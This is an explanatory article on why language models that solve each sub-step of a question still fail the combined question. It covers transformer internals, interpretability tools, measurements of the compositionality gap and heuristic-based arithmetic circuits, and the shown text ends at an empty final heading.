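# Gating and composition failures in language models: why correct sub-computations fail to combine into correct final answers

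## How a language model builds an answer, and where combining can fail

Gating and composition failures are errors in which a language model has the facts or rules needed to answer a question but still gets it wrong. They occur on questions that require more than one step. To answer "In what year was the author of this book born?", a model needs one step to get from the title to the author and another to get from the author to a year. Each step is a *sub-computation*. A *composition failure* occurs when a model performs both steps correctly in separate questions but fails when a single question requires both. This can arise at several points inside the model. In a gating failure, for instance, a component that works on other inputs does not activate on this one.

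Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested models on pairs of this kind. In one example, the book is *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, whose author, John Boyne, was born in 1971. Boyne is the *bridge entity*, the intermediate result that links the two steps. A plausible wrong answer is 2006, the year the book came out.

### How the scores add up

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to each vector and adds it, so each token position holds a running total of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and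 colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the *residual stream*.

Each layer contains two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information between positions. A head at the question mark, for instance, computes a weight for every token up to that point, mixes the information at those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the question mark's vector. *Feed-forward layers*, usually called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) in papers, work on one position at a time. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, each with an input pattern and an output vector. How well the current vector matches the pattern determines a coefficient, and the neuron adds its output vector multiplied by that coefficient. A neuron with a coefficient near zero therefore adds almost nothing. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva,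 Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found that the words an output vector favours often share a theme. One vector, for example, favours "drinks", "coffee" and "tea". Roughly speaking, heads move information between positions, while MLPs transform it and recall facts, which is how Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide the work in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a *logit*, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely next token.

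A little algebra shows why so many components can have a hand in one answer. Write e for the starting vector at the final position, a₁ and m₁ for what the heads and the MLP of the first layer add there, and so on up to layer n. The final vector is

h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Treat "1971" as a single token and let u be its stored vector. Its score is the product u·h, and a product with a sum splits into pieces:

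u·h = u·e + u·a₁ + u·m₁ + … + u·aₙ + u·mₙ

So each component adds or subtracts its own number of points for 1971 and for every other token in the vocabulary. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that, for any one input, multiplies all the contributions by roughly the same factor. It also covers only direct contributions. Each component also changes the input to later components, and these indirect effects may not simply add up, because a neuron's coefficient is not proportional to its input.

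*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that models recall facts in this additive way. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads raise the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome, and other heads raise the scores of countries, such as Italy and Spain. Suppose the first group adds 3 points each to Italy and Rome, and the second adds 3 each to Italy and Spain. Italy wins with 6 points, although each group alone would leave it tied with another answer. These heads also "misfire". For example, a head that extracts basketball from the name Michael Jordan does so even when the prompt is about his country. Usually the rest of the sum outweighs this.

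A *forward pass* is one trip through all the layers, and it produces one token. Information moves only upward during the pass, so if a model goes from the title to Boyne and from Boyne to 1971, the second step has to happen in layers above the ones that produced the name. A model that writes out its reasoning avoids this constraint, because "John Boyne" becomes part of the input to the next pass. Most of the evidence from inside models concerns the harder case, answering without written steps. It also comes mainly from small models whose weights anyone can download. Chughtai and colleagues worked chiefly on one with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading commercial systems have.

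### Tools for looking inside

The *logit lens* applies the model's own output scoring to the vector at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. On the book question, it might rank "Boyne" high about halfway through the layers and "1971" high in a later layer. Middle layers can hold information in a form that the output scoring does not detect, so a blank result is weak evidence that the information is missing.

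A *linear probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train separately from the model to predict some quantity, such as the author's birth year, from vectors recorded on many inputs. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the vectors contain the quantity in an accessible form, but the model may not use it.

*Activation patching* replaces an internal activation with one from another run or layer and measures the change in the output. A researcher might run the model on Boyne's book and on a book by another author, copy one head's output from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer moves towards the other author's year.

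*Ablation* tests whether a component matters by replacing its output with zero or an average. If the answer stays the same, either the component was irrelevant in this case or something else did the same job.

Patching and ablation generally give better evidence about causes than the lens and the probe, because they change the computation rather than only reading it. With enough of these interventions, researchers can identify a *circuit*, the subset of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task.

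### How the book question goes wrong

The simplest explanation for a wrong year is a *missing computation*, where the model has no internal process that produces the needed step on this kind of input. Perhaps the training text hardly ever mentioned Boyne's birth, and no head or neuron turns his name into a year. The model then also fails to answer the direct question "When was John Boyne born?" This is not a composition failure, because there is nothing to combine, although the model's output can look similar in both cases.

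A model can correctly answer "Who wrote it?" with Boyne and "When was Boyne born?" with 1971, yet still get the combined question wrong. The *compositionality gap* is the share of questions a model gets wrong as a whole, among those whose parts it answers correctly. At least four different processes inside the model could cause this failure.

In a *gating failure*, the components that retrieve a writer's birth year work, but this question does not activate them. A neuron responds only when the incoming vector resembles its pattern, and a long title in the middle of the question may make the vector too different from the one the plain question produces. The fault may also lie in an earlier *gate*, which is any component whose activity scales, blocks or selects the contribution of other components. For example, the birth-year neurons may work, but a head that normally switches them on in response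 to the word "born" may stay inactive.

In *interference*, by contrast, the right components do run and raise the score for 1971, but another year scores higher. Models contain many *heuristics*, simple local rules learned in training that map one pattern in the input to a set of favoured outputs. One might raise the score of a book's publication year wherever its title and the word "year" occur together. Another might raise the scores of years after 2000 in any question about a popular novel. If the correct route adds 5 points to 1971 and these two heuristics each add 3 to 2006, the model outputs 2006, by 6 to 5, although the largest single contribution went to 1971.

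In a *chaining failure*, the model computes Boyne in the first step, but the second step does not use that result. The name may emerge in a layer above the one that could have used it, or at a token position from which no attention head copies it. The second step may still run on other information and produce a year associated with the book instead of with Boyne. This diagnosis calls for some caution, because Khandelwal and Pavlick found that a model can correctly go from a film to its director's birth year with no detectable trace of the director on the way. If the logit lens never shows "Boyne", the chain may have broken, or the model may not have used one.

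The remaining case is *readout failure*, in which the steps succeed but the model doesn't output the result. For example, a probe recovers 1971 from a late layer, but the model writes something else. The value might lie in directions of the vector that barely affect the output scores, or a later layer might obscure it.

### Where the categories blur

This last possibility complicates the scheme because a single failure can fit two categories. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, studied small models that miscount how often a word occurs in a list. A probe can decode the right count through nearly the whole network, but an MLP close to the output overwrites it with a fixed wrong number. This is a readout failure, since the model represents the correct count but doesn't output it. It is also interference, since a wrong contribution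 outweighs the right one.

"Readout failure" and "interference" are both accurate descriptions. A layer can only add to the residual stream, so apparent overwriting is the addition of a vector that cancels or outweighs what was there. Elhage and colleagues point out that information, once added, persists unless another layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do this by writing the negative of what they read. "Readout failure" therefore describes what a probe finds, and "interference" describes what cancelled or outweighed it. "Interference" is more informative when researchers have identified the components that push the wrong answer. If they have only a decodable value and a wrong output, the evidence supports only "readout failure."

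The line between gating failure and missing computation is also blurry. A component that never responds to a certain phrasing is effectively missing for that phrasing. It counts as a gating failure if something can switch the component on, such as a rewording, an example in the prompt, or a patch from another run. A birth-year step that stays idle because no author's name reached it fits the definitions of both gating failure and chaining failure. Chaining failure seems the better name, since the step is idle because the name was not passed on.

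### Other meanings of gating and routing

Papers on this subject do not share a vocabulary. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026), a "gating" error occurs when the model does not enter answer mode, and its top-scoring token is a punctuation mark or the start of a hedge rather than one of the possible answers. A "binding" error occurs when the model produces one of the possible answers but picks the wrong one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses "gate heads" for attention heads that affect whether a model reports a change that the experimenters made to its activations, and "router heads" for those that help select the location it reports.

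Architecture designers use both *routing* and *gating* for parts that they build in on purpose. *Routing* usually means sending each token to a few out of many "expert" sub-networks, as in *Self-Routing* (2026). The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the word when a router selects and weights attention heads, and reserves *gating* for a factor that continuously scales a head's output up or down. Venkatesh uses "routing failure" to mean that a correct value does not reach the output. Karim and colleagues define a related measure, "routing efficiency", as the information about the right answer that the model's choice reflects, divided by the information about it that the model's internal state contains.

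From here on, a gating failure occurs only when a working sub-computation stays inactive on an input that needs it. The gate heads of Zou and colleagues count as gates in this sense because they can suppress a report even when the router heads supply a location. Most of what Karim and colleagues call gating errors falls outside this definition, since a model that replies with a comma has a problem with the format of the task. What Venkatesh calls routing failures are readout failures. *Routing* on its own keeps its architectural meaning.

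### What each diagnosis calls for

If no part of the model links Boyne to 1971, rewording the question will produce the year only by luck. Someone has to train the model on the fact or put it in the prompt. More data is not enough to supply some missing computations. A model with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass, so a task that needs more requires a different architecture or written intermediate steps. Venkatesh also distinguishes failures of representation, which call for better training or architecture, from cases where a value exists in the model but does not reach the output, which call for finding the circuit that intercepts it.

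There are more ways to try to fix a composition failure, because the model already has the pieces of the answer. Asking for the author first may help when the model fails to connect one step to the next. Weakening a bad heuristic may allow the model to give the right year. On long prompts that contained the answer, Karim and colleagues took one small model from no correct answers to nearly all correct just by repeating the relevant value close to the question. None of these fixes is guaranteed to work, and a component that misleads the model about Boyne may be useful on other questions.

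The two kinds of failure are easy to confuse, which can lead to the wrong fix. Someone who sees only "2006" may conclude that the model has no information about Boyne's birth and train it on a fact it already has, while the heuristic that favours publication years continues to outweigh that fact.

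## Measuring failure on questions whose parts are solved

A researcher can measure how often a model knows both parts of the book question but misses the whole by asking it the full question and each part separately, for many different books. Ofir Press and colleagues measured such a rate in 2022, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, and called it the compositionality gap. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts that each required recalling two facts, as Khandelwal and Pavlick describe. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) cites them for the finding that the gap persists across model sizes, and reports the same for three sizes of the older GPT-2. After fine-tuning on single-fact questions, each size of GPT-2 answered 93 or 94% of those questions correctly, but only about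 1% of two-step questions.

### Two quantities under one name

Papers now use the name for two different quantities. Suppose a researcher has asked a model many composite questions and, separately, all of their parts. Let

- B be the share of questions whose parts the model all answers correctly,
- W be the share it answers correctly as a whole,
- F be the share where it gets every part right and the whole wrong.

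The compositionality gap as defined earlier is a conditional failure rate, F / B, but other papers report a difference in accuracy, B − W. Papers also disagree about which definition Press and colleagues originally gave. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits them with the conditional idea, failure on questions whose single facts the model knows, while *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) credits them with the difference.

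The choice matters because models sometimes get the whole right after missing a part. Call the share of these lucky answers L. The questions with everything right count in both B and W, so they cancel, leaving

B − W = F − L

Lucky answers therefore hide failures, so the difference can be zero or negative while F / B is well above zero. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern on questions that join several conditions. Models scored higher on the joined questions than on the separate ones, but they still failed some joined questions after answering every part correctly.

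Alazraki and colleagues built AgentCoMa, a benchmark whose 180 test questions each have a commonsense step followed by one arithmetic operation. In one example, a garage contains one power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, one leaf blower and seven screwdrivers. All electrical items must go in a weatherproof cabinet, and the question is how many items that is. The commonsense sub-question asks which items go in the cabinet. The arithmetic sub-question names them and asks for the total, which is five.

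Across 16 models with 3 to 141 billion parameters, B averaged 80% and W averaged 51%, a difference of 29 points. If models had answered the whole correctly only when they had solved both parts, F would also be 29 points, and F / B would be 29/80, or about 36%. That is the lowest failure rate consistent with these averages. The actual rate is higher. Alazraki and colleagues found that models had solved both parts in 74% of their failures on the whole. Since 49% of answers to the whole were wrong, F is about 0.74 × 49, or 36 points, and F / B is about 45%. The 7-point difference between this F and the minimum of 29 comes from lucky answers, where models got the whole right without solving both parts.

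Smaller and larger models also look more alike when compared by the difference than by the failure rate. The difference is about 33 points for the six models with up to 8 billion parameters and 26 points for the ten larger ones, while their failure rates, calculated as above, are roughly 59% and 36%.

### What two imperfect steps predict

A model can score lower on whole questions than on their parts without any composition failure. If it gets each of two steps right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. A model with no trouble combining steps would therefore score 81% on the composite questions. For n steps, the baseline is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where pᵢ is the model's accuracy on step i. With ten steps at 90% each, the baseline is 35%.

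This baseline assumes that each step succeeds as often inside the whole question as it does alone, and that the steps' errors are independent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states both assumptions. Errors can be correlated even in a model with no composition problem. If its training data covers Boyne well, for instance, it will probably get both his books and his birth year right. When each of two steps is right 90% of the time, the share of questions with both right can range from 80%, if the errors never coincide, to 90%, if they always do. Measuring B directly is therefore safer than multiplying the step accuracies.

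Alazraki and colleagues report results that allow both comparisons. They also ran the 16 models on Bamboogle, a set of two-fact questions by Press and colleagues, and on MultiArith, a set of two-step arithmetic problems. All figures below are average percentages.

| Who answered what | Step 1 | Step 2 | Product | Both parts right (B) | Whole right (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, AgentCoMa | 88 | 90 | 79 | 80 | 51 |
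| Non-expert humans, AgentCoMa | 84 | 89 | 75 | 79 | 83 |
| Models, Bamboogle | 70 | 68 | 48 | 53 | 52 |
| Models, MultiArith | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 97 |

On Bamboogle, errors on the parts do coincide, so B is higher than the product. The models' score of 52% is almost exactly what their knowledge of the parts predicts, but this does not rule out composition failures. Over 80% of the wrong answers on whole Bamboogle questions involved a missed part, so F / B could be as high as 18% if lucky answers offset those failures.

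On AgentCoMa, by contrast, 51% is far below either baseline. The human results suggest that the questions themselves are not the cause. The 45 crowd-workers, who had no calculators, got the whole question right slightly more often than they got both parts right. Different people answered the parts and the whole of each question, so B does not describe any one person's performance, but combining the steps evidently added little difficulty.

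A preliminary run on eight closed models from OpenAI and Google gave mixed results. One model scored 94% and 98% on the two steps. Multiplying these scores predicts 92% on the full questions, but the model scored only 67%. Another model scored 72% and 76% on the steps, which predicts 55%, but it scored 68%. The OpenAI models answered only 60 questions, so these numbers are rough.

In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) linked pairs of grade-school word problems so that the answer to one became a number X in the other. They then subtracted the product of a model's accuracies on the separate problems from its accuracy on the pairs. Most models scored below that product on the pairs. Cheaper models often did about as well as larger models from the same family on single problems, but their shortfall on the pairs was 2 to 12 times as large.

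The baseline matters even more for longer chains. *R-Horizon* (2025) chained up to five problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-235B-Thinking fell from 93.7% on single problems to 69.2% on chains of five, which is close to the baseline of about 72% for five independent problems at 93.7% each. On the 2025 problems, the same model fell from 92.3% to 29.2%, where the baseline is about 67%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 87.3% to 24.6%, where it is about 51%.

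A model can score below the product for reasons other than failing to pass a result along. In *R-Horizon*, errors within individual problems grew quickly as chains got longer, and models often stopped before answering every problem. Errors in the links between problems were comparatively rare. *h1* (2025) argues that the product is too optimistic for long chains because a model must also keep track of intermediate values, and may do so less reliably as the chain grows.

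### Eighteen tasks without written steps

Khandelwal and Pavlick studied models that have to answer immediately. The model sees ten solved examples and a new input, then must write the output. The 18 tasks include finding a word's opposite and translating that into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, and naming the capital of a landmark's country. For tasks where the steps can go in either order, such as the opposite and the translation, a question counts as solvable only if the model gets the steps right in both orders.

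They define the gap as the share of examples with every step right and the composition wrong, but the rates they report are conditional, F / B. For Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, the rate ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Across tasks, the share of examples with all steps solved had no correlation with the share where the model also solved the composition.

Larger models did better on these tasks, although size had not helped GPT-2 or GPT-3. Khandelwal and Pavlick pooled four of the tasks, with 100 examples each, and found that the rate fell from 72% for the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 39% for the 405-billion-parameter version. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. The gains shrank as the models grew, and there was no gain between Llama 3 70B and the instruction-tuned 405B.

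Some of these errors may occur because the model misunderstands the task. The prompts usually do not name the relation, so a model that sees titles paired with years has to infer that the year is the author's birth year, not the year of publication. A model that infers the wrong rule will fail even if it could have combined the steps.

### How far written reasoning closes the gap

Writing out the steps should narrow the gap. On the same four tasks, Khandelwal and Pavlick found a failure rate of 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. The rate was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. The OpenAI comparison is harder to interpret because OpenAI has not disclosed how its two models differ.

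The AgentCoMa results are less encouraging, because the difference was still 29 points even though all the models wrote out their reasoning. It was as large for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning as for ordinary instruction-tuned ones. Alazraki and colleagues also tried self-ask, a prompting method from Press and colleagues in which the model asks and answers its own sub-questions, but this only reduced the difference to 27 points.

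Both studies limited reasoning to about 2,000 tokens and counted a model as wrong if it ran out before answering. Whole questions probably need more tokens than their parts, so the limit may exaggerate the gap for reasoning models.

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ordering and comparing historical events, and found that more room for reasoning made a large difference. Qwen3-8B normally had room for one to four sentences of reasoning. With up to 16,000 tokens, it solved 23 of the 32 questions it had failed despite knowing the facts. It still failed between 19% and 29% of solvable questions, depending on how many events they involved. The remaining failure rate was only 4% on questions that asked for a full ranking, but 53% on those that asked which events came after a given one.

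The measured failure rate is higher in mathematics. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) splits 354 competition-style problems into intermediate steps. It counts a composition failure when a model solves each tested step at least once in eight attempts but never solves the whole problem, even with the intermediate answers supplied. Each of six models failed this way on 33 to 48% of the problems, or 24 to 37% after likely grading errors were removed. The set contains only problems that one small model had failed after solving their steps, so these rates do not describe mathematics in general.

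Every step of a model's written reasoning can also be correct when its final answer is wrong. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) gave three models all the evidence they needed and had people check each step. In 132 of 484 wrong answers, or 27%, every step was sound, but the reasoning was directed at the wrong target or did not support the answer given. Asked whether *Please Give* or *Moonstruck* had the director who was born first, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was older, then answered *Please Give*.

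*When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tested four models that take audio input and found that step-by-step prompting raised accuracy on factual questions for all four, but lowered it on mathematics for two. Overall, written reasoning closes much of the gap on short factual chains and less of it on other tasks. None of these studies tested the frontier models of late 2026. The strongest models Wang and colleagues compared were gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V3.1, so current systems may have a much smaller gap.

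### Other reasons a gap can appear

A model may get a part right by luck. Suppose it answers each of two steps correctly on a random 90% of attempts. Passing both sub-questions once then doesn't help predict the next attempt, and the model will fail 19% of the whole questions that count as solvable even if it combines steps perfectly. If it instead reliably knew 90% of the facts and never got the others right, F / B would be zero, though its scores on the individual steps would be the same.

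To filter out this noise, Yu and colleagues accepted a question only if the model passed the usual sub-questions and also answered several paraphrases of every fact consistently. This removed 15 to 44% of the questions that the usual check would have accepted and lowered the failure rates by 2.5 to 9.8 points. Noise therefore explains part of the gap, but most of it remained. Grading errors also inflate the gap: of 251 apparent failures that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 28% were scoring or format problems in which the reasoning was largely correct.

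A model may also fail because of how the whole question is worded. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-step chains and phrased each whole question in more than one way. Gemma-3-1B answered every single-fact question correctly. It got 11 chains right under each of two phrasings but only 9 right under both, so its success on 4 of the 20 chains depended on the wording. A typical error was to stop at the bridge entity, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

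Whole questions also tend to be longer and contain details that one of the steps does not need. When Alazraki and colleagues added the irrelevant numbers to the commonsense sub-questions, average accuracy fell from 88% to 81%. Multiplying 81% by the 90% accuracy on the arithmetic gives an expected accuracy of 73%, still far above the actual 51%. Hosseini and colleagues found that some models missed the first problem of a pair merely because a second one followed it. But an unrelated first problem did little harm to performance on the second, and models struggled mainly when they had to use the first problem's answer.

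Shortcuts can make composition failures look more or less common than they are. A model that has memorised the answer to a part will pass that part without being able to do the step, then fail the whole question when the step has a new input. Hosseini and colleagues tested for this by changing a number in the original problems. Most models did about as well on the changed versions, so memorisation was not a major cause of failure there. A model can also take a shortcut on the whole question. If it always answers "Washington, D.C." for a national park, it will often name the right capital without identifying the country, and the question will count as a successful composition.

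Finally, the list of parts may be incomplete. To rank six events, a model needs to know six dates and sort them, but the sub-questions of Yu and colleagues tested only the dates. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out the last step of each problem because its answer would have given away the solution. When they reviewed failures, they found that some breakdowns lacked a necessary step. If the model cannot do the untested step, the failure is scored as a composition failure but is actually a missing computation.

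### Inside the models that fail AgentCoMa

Alazraki and colleagues also looked for internal causes. A test of how predictable a text is to a model suggested that questions mixing commonsense and arithmetic are less familiar from training than either part alone. They also found that Llama 3.1 8B, while writing its answer, gave 70.8% of its attention to the question when the question was whole, compared with 71.5% for the commonsense part and 72.2% for the arithmetic part. This difference of about one point is statistically significant, but it seems too small to explain much of the model's 35-point loss in accuracy.

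For each kind of question, Alazraki and colleagues identified the neurons that contributed most to the model's internal representation of the correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons for whole questions overlapped 39% with those for the arithmetic parts and only 3% with those for the commonsense parts. In GeneralReasoner 4B, the figures were 54% and 10%. They conclude that the models treat the whole question as arithmetic and leave the commonsense neurons largely inactive, which would be a gating failure.

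The overlap may have a simpler explanation. The whole question about the garage and its arithmetic part have the same correct answer, five, while the answer to the commonsense part is a list of tools. A method that looks for neurons linked to the correct answer might find similar neurons for the whole question and the arithmetic part, regardless of how the model processes them. A more direct test of gating failure would be to activate the commonsense neurons while the model answers the whole question and check whether it then gets the right number.

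## Simple rules whose outputs are added together

A list of active neurons, like the ones from AgentCoMa, shows little about what each neuron contributes. Researchers have learned the most about this from short arithmetic problems, because they can run a model on nearly every possible input and see when each neuron responds. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that, in the models they studied, many neurons each respond to a rough pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of all the answers that fit it. The correct answer usually fits the most patterns, so it gets the highest score. They call this mechanism a *bag of heuristics*. They found no evidence that the models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =" by following a procedure like column subtraction or by recalling memorised answers.

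### Finding the neurons that matter

The models were two sizes of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the older Pythia and GPT-J, with 6 to 7 billion each. Most of the detailed results come from Llama 3 8B. Every prompt has four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign. Llama 3 has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, so it produces the full answer in one forward pass.

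Nikankin and colleagues found the circuit by activation patching. They copied the output of one attention head or MLP at a time from a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" into the run on "226 − 68 =". They used only prompts that the model answers correctly.

Only a few attention heads mattered. Three of them work for every operator, copying information to the equals sign from one token each: the first number, the operator and the second number. The MLP in the first layer adds details about each number, such as whether it is above 100 or ends in 8. The answer forms at the equals sign in the second half of the network. Linear probes could read it reliably only at that position, from layer 16 of 32 onwards. When the team replaced the output of every component outside the circuit with an average, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the correct answer's score.

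In the late MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) are enough to produce correct answers. The sets for different operators only partly overlap. The team recorded each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300 and looked for patterns. Some neurons respond when the answer falls in a range. One in layer 24, for example, is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others respond to a remainder, for example when the first number is even, or to a digit pattern, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. A few respond when the two numbers are equal, which in subtraction favours the answer 0. In division, some neurons favour a small set of unrelated results, such as 4, 5 and 7.

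Neurons that depend on both numbers often raise the scores of the matching answers directly. Those that depend on only one often can't, because knowing that the first number is even, for example, reveals little about the result. Later layers seem to use these neurons' output as input.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one of these patterns. A neuron matched a pattern if at least 60% of the prompts that fit the pattern were among the neuron's strongest prompts. The labels are therefore approximate. A neuron labelled "result between 150 and 180" can miss many results in that range. Nikankin and colleagues chose the patterns by eye, so the categories may reflect what people find easy to recognise.

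### Removing a rule

If the labels are right, removing a heuristic should lower accuracy more on prompts that fit it than on other prompts. For each heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 prompts that fit and 100 that did not, then set that heuristic's neurons to zero. Accuracy on the prompts that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. For most heuristics, accuracy fell less on the other prompts.

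The damage was only partial because some neurons do not respond to every prompt that fits their pattern, and because several other heuristics also contribute to each answer. To account for this, the team ran a second test in which they listed all the heuristics that a prompt fits and removed the neurons that best matched them. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that the prompt does not fit. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The two numbers and the operator are enough to predict which neurons an answer depends on, which is stronger evidence than the labels alone.

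Llama 3 8B gets 97% of these additions right but only 84% of the multiplications. To find out why it fails on some prompts, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. On average, more heuristic neurons matched the failed prompts than the successful ones, but together those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score. They conclude that the rules promote the right answer too weakly. For instance, some neurons may not respond to a prompt that fits their pattern, which would be a gating failure at the level of individual neurons.

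This explanation is based on a slight difference in a small sample, and nobody counted the points for the wrong answer the model gave, only those for the right answer. If the wrong answer's total was unusually high, the failure was interference.

### What later work added

The arithmetic circuit needs little communication between tokens. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *All for One*, mainly on Llama 3 8B, using sums of two and three numbers. For almost half of the layers, they replaced each token's vector with an average over many prompts that had the same token in the same place, which erased any information about the other numbers. In the next two layers, they let only the last token receive information from the others. After that, the rest of the computation used only the last token.

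With these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the A + B + C problems that it normally gets right. All the work that depends on the particular numbers can therefore happen at the last token, in the second half of the network, and the model does not need to add A and B at an earlier token, store the result there and add C afterwards. The same restrictions preserved 71% of correct multiplications and only 31% of correct answers to A − B + C, which Llama 3 8B solves only 30% of the time without the restrictions.

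The restricted model could also complete "The sum of 3 and 4 is", but it almost always failed when the same sum appeared in a story about cookies or a line of Python. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that the same small set of late-layer neurons handles equations, word problems and code in three small Llama 3 models. The failures could still be consistent with this finding if the formats differ mainly in how the numbers reach the last token, and less in how the model processes them there.

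Naganna and colleagues also took problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failed runs use the same circuit in a different state, which would make many of these errors gating failures. But the copied activations come from layers where probes can already read the answer, so the patch may just transfer the finished answer. One of their controls copies activations from a problem with different numbers, but it cannot distinguish these explanations, because such a patch should fail whether the original repair works by transferring an answer or by setting the rules correctly.

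*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate groups of MLP neurons for different digit positions, with one group working on the units and another on the tens. This is unexpected in models that store a whole number such as 158 as one token. The study presents the finding as evidence that models do arithmetic partly through an organised, digit-by-digit process and not only through a loose collection of rules.

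### How partial rules pick out one answer

The earlier equation for a token's score had one term for each MLP. That term splits further, because an MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs. Let cₙ be the coefficient of neuron n on the current input, and let wₙ(t) be the points that its output vector gives to token t per unit of coefficient. The score of t is then

s(t) = b(t) + c₁w₁(t) + c₂w₂(t) + c₃w₃(t) + …

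where b(t) covers the starting vector and the attention heads. Training fixes the values wₙ(t), and the input changes only the coefficients. The right answer r beats a wrong answer q when s(r) − s(q) is positive, and

s(r) − s(q) = b(r) − b(q) + c₁[w₁(r) − w₁(q)] + c₂[w₂(r) − w₂(q)] + …

A neuron that adds equal points to r and q does not affect this difference. No single neuron has to identify the right answer, as long as for each wrong answer, some neurons add enough more points to the right answer than to that wrong one.

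A simplified example with invented scores uses two rules to add 47 and 38. The first rule estimates that the sum is about 83. It gives 6 points to 83, one point less for each step away, and none to numbers more than five away. The second rule gives 4 points to every number ending in 5, because 7 + 8 ends in 5. Only 85 gets points from both rules.

| Answer | Rough size | Last digit | Total | Total if the last-digit rule gives only 1 point | Total with no rough-size rule |
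|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 83 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 84 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **85** | **4** | **4** | **8** | **5** | **4** |
| 95 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

With both rules at full strength, the correct answer, 85, beats 83 by 8 points to 6, even though the rough-size rule alone gives 83 more points. If the last-digit rule weakens from 4 points to 1, 83 wins by 6 to 5. 85 needs more than 2 points from that rule to stay ahead. If the rough-size rule fails completely, all numbers ending in 5 tie, and some small unrelated effect decides between 75, 85 and 95. Weakening the last-digit rule therefore produces a near miss with the wrong last digit, while losing the rough-size rule can produce an answer that is off by a multiple of ten.

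Interference can produce the same wrong answer even when both rules work correctly. If a third, unrelated rule gives 3 points to 83, the model answers 83 by 9 points to 8. The right answer's total stays at 8, whereas it fell to 5 when the last-digit rule weakened. A measurement like the one Nikankin and colleagues made on failed prompts would detect the weakened last-digit rule but miss the third rule.

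There is a mathematical reason why single neurons tend to be so rough. Suppose a neuron adds one amount, g(x), for the first number and another, h(y), for the second, and responds when the total is above zero. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then g(1) + h(4) and g(2) + h(3) are both positive. Together they equal g(1) + h(3) plus g(2) + h(4), so at least one of these two must also be positive. The neuron therefore also responds to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, and it can't serve as an exact detector for sums of 5. Exactness requires either several neurons or an extra layer. (Llama 3's neurons multiply two such totals, so the limit is less strict for them.)

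Adding rough signals works best when their errors differ. Small networks that learn only modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, can contain several parallel circuits that each pick the wrong answer on about a third of inputs. The sum of their outputs is almost always right, because their errors look random and are spread over different wrong answers, while their correct contributions add up on the same answer. If several circuits favored the same wrong answer, adding more of them would not help.

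### Two paths through one sum

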